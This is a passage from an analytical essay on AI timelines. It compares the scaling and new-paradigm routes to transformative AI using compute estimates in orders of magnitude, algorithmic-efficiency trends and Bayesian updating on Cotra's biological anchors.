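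Yudkowsky had a different reason for expecting earlier dates. As Astral Codex Ten summarises it, transformative AI will come sooner than Cotra thinks because either deep learning will succeed quickly or somebody will invent something better in the meantime. According to the blog, the first turned out to be true.

This sum gave 44% and 58%, and it is a sound argument for early dates. Yudkowsky allowed for both routes. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes him saying that if AGI came in 2025, it might be "via a route that some modern researchers do know how to take". But fast progress by one route is no evidence for the other, so someone who gave Yudkowsky credit for the early date should not also become more confident that a new paradigm will come first.

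The absence of a new paradigm since 2020 is only weak evidence against one arriving later. If the chance of one arriving was 2% a year, the chance of seeing none in six years was 89%. At 10% a year, it was still 53%. The absence is mainly evidence against forecasts of an almost immediate breakthrough.

### How much of the 12 OOMs developers have used

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold (4 OOMs) in all. The largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a figure is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 3.7 OOMs above GPT-3.

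Some 2026 models are probably larger. *Over eight months of progress in two* guesses from Anthropic's total supply of compute that the company trained Claude Mythos with about 10²⁷ FLOP. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates a similar figure from the hardware. A 300-megawatt cluster can perform at most about 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, so three months at 40% of that speed would give about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. If these estimates are right, Mythos is an exception, since Kaplan's figures put most of Anthropic's 2026 models below 10²⁶ FLOP.

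Effective compute has grown much more than physical compute. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year for six years, they have added 2.9 OOMs to the 4 from physical compute.

| What is counted | OOMs above GPT-3 | OOMs left of the 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 4 | 8 |
| Effective compute, if algorithms improve threefold a year | 7 | 5 |
| Effective compute, if algorithms improve tenfold a year | 10 | 2 |

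The middle row is the most reasonable single estimate. It is one OOM higher than the count behind the update to Carlsmith's figures, which assumed the largest runs had only just passed 10²⁶ FLOP. It agrees with Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), which puts growth in effective compute at about 15-fold a year, or 1.2 OOMs. Astral Codex Ten's estimate of 10.7-fold a year would give slightly over 6 OOMs in six years.

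Estimating how much compute old methods would have needed to match a new model requires deciding what counts as matching it. This is a deeper source of uncertainty in these totals than the spread of the estimates. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) explains that no single benchmark can fairly compare models of very different ability, and that text prediction, the usual measure, misses the gains from reasoning training. If the methods of 2020 could never have matched today's models at some tasks, no finite number of OOMs describes the improvement on those tasks.

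Developers can't reach 10³⁵ FLOP just by buying more hardware in the foreseeable future. If physical compute grew fivefold a year, the remaining 8 OOMs would take about 11 years. But Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate the 8 OOMs would take 20 years. Chips would become about 3.4 OOMs cheaper in that time if the price trend continued, so developers would have to get the other 4.6 OOMs by spending more or training for longer. If all of it came from spending, a training run that costs $500 million today would cost $20 trillion.

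Growth may well slow sooner. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. According to the same analysis, growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers use more chips. The leading companies' compute has also been growing faster than the world's supply because they have been taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world total at the end of 2025. That left room to grow, but no company's share can rise forever. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* still projects steep growth over the next few years, with the largest runs going from 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to 2 × 10²⁸ by 2028, although the larger model may not have enough data to make full use of the compute.

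The bound is much closer in effective compute. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the remaining 5 OOMs would take a little over four years with fivefold annual growth in physical compute, and nearly six with 2.5-fold growth. The 12-OOM mark would then fall in 2031 or 2032. Some algorithmic gains depend on scale, so slower growth in compute could also slow algorithmic progress and delay this date.

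The race between ideas and scaling is less clear-cut than the yearly percentages make it look, because what people call scaling now depends on a steady supply of smaller ideas, which contribute nearly as many orders of magnitude a year as hardware does. The two competing routes are therefore scaling combined with these smaller ideas, and a distinct breakthrough that would make that combination unnecessary.

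AI may be speeding up both routes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR studied Anthropic and found that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thinks AI doing research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. If this doubled the yearly chances of both routes, from 2% and 3% to 4% and 6%, ideas would still come first two times in five, but the chance of transformative AI within 20 years would rise from 64% to 87%. Redwood Research's median guess is that software improvements alone would add about 6 OOMs of effective compute in the first year after AI fully automates AI research at a company. That would be enough to pass the 12-OOM mark from today's level, though Redwood stresses that such estimates are speculative.

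Developers might also choose to go more slowly than they could. OpenAI has proposed that companies agree to limit how well their models predict text until they have better ways of monitoring them. A cap on compute alone would hold back scaling but leave researchers free to look for ways to use less compute, so it would make the new-idea route more likely to come first. A cap on prediction would restrain both routes, at least in pretraining. A METR employee quoted by thezvi prefers a cap on prediction for a similar reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

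### Passing a level without transformative AI

Each time developers pass a level of compute without producing transformative AI, forecasters can rule out requirements below that level, just as an upper bound lets them rule out requirements above it. Cotra used this reasoning to justify putting almost no probability below 10²³ FLOP.

Suppose a forecaster in 2020 divided her credence among four possibilities for 2020 methods. Developers have since passed 7 orders of magnitude of effective compute, and she concludes that this was not enough.

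| What the methods of 2020 need | Before | After deleting the first row | After also considering how much AI improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 OOMs | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 to 12 OOMs | 40% | 57% | 78% |
| More than 12 OOMs | 15% | 21% | 15% |
| They fail at any scale | 15% | 21% | 7% |

In the third column she renormalises, and her credence that a new idea is needed rises from 15% to 21%. This would be right if she had learned only that transformative AI had not arrived, but she has also seen models go from writing paragraphs to doing a day's skilled work. She thinks such progress is more likely if the requirement is only a few OOMs away. In the last column she assumes it is twice as likely if the methods need 8 to 12 OOMs as if they need more, and four times as likely as if they fail at every scale. Her credence that a new idea is needed then falls to 7%.

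The likelihoods are invented, and a sceptic could choose others. She might say that methods which eventually fail would look just as impressive until they failed. Forecasters have little experience that could resolve this. thezvi quotes Yudkowsky commenting on OpenAI's record of pretraining loss that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. But the sceptic should simply renormalise only if she thinks recent progress is equally likely on every hypothesis.

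The bound allows for a few years of development, so it also matters how long developers have had with each level of compute. GPT-4, released in 2023, was about 2.3 OOMs above GPT-3 in physical compute and between 3.5 and 4 in effective compute. Developers have had more than three years to build on models of that size, so a requirement below about 4 OOMs now looks very unlikely. A forecaster should also lower her credence in requirements of 5 to 7 OOMs, but not yet to zero, because developers have had only months with the largest models of 2026.

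Astral Codex Ten argues that Cotra's anchor based on a horizon of seconds must be too low, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and has not transformed the world. It also considers a horizon of years unlikely, because people can split most long projects into shorter tasks. The first argument is somewhat loose, because Cotra's horizon measures training episodes, while the evidence concerns tasks that finished models complete. Her median for the seconds anchor, 10³¹ FLOP, is also about one order of magnitude above today's effective compute.

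A forecaster who accepts an upper bound and also rules out low requirements has to fit her remaining probability into a narrow range. Suppose she is certain that 12 OOMs would be enough and 7 would not, and spreads her credence evenly over the five in between. Each of those five then has a 20% chance of containing the requirement. With effective compute growing by about one OOM a year, a separate breakthrough with a 2% yearly chance would come first only about one time in 20. If she instead gave even 7% to the possibility that present methods fail at any scale, that doubt would add more to the chance of a new idea coming first than the possibility of a breakthrough arriving before there is enough compute.

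A method that nobody has thought of could still need little compute, so Byrnes can keep his estimate for brain-like AI however large training runs become. But if he accepts the bound, he has to reconsider how much time anyone has left to find that algorithm before present methods produce transformative AI.
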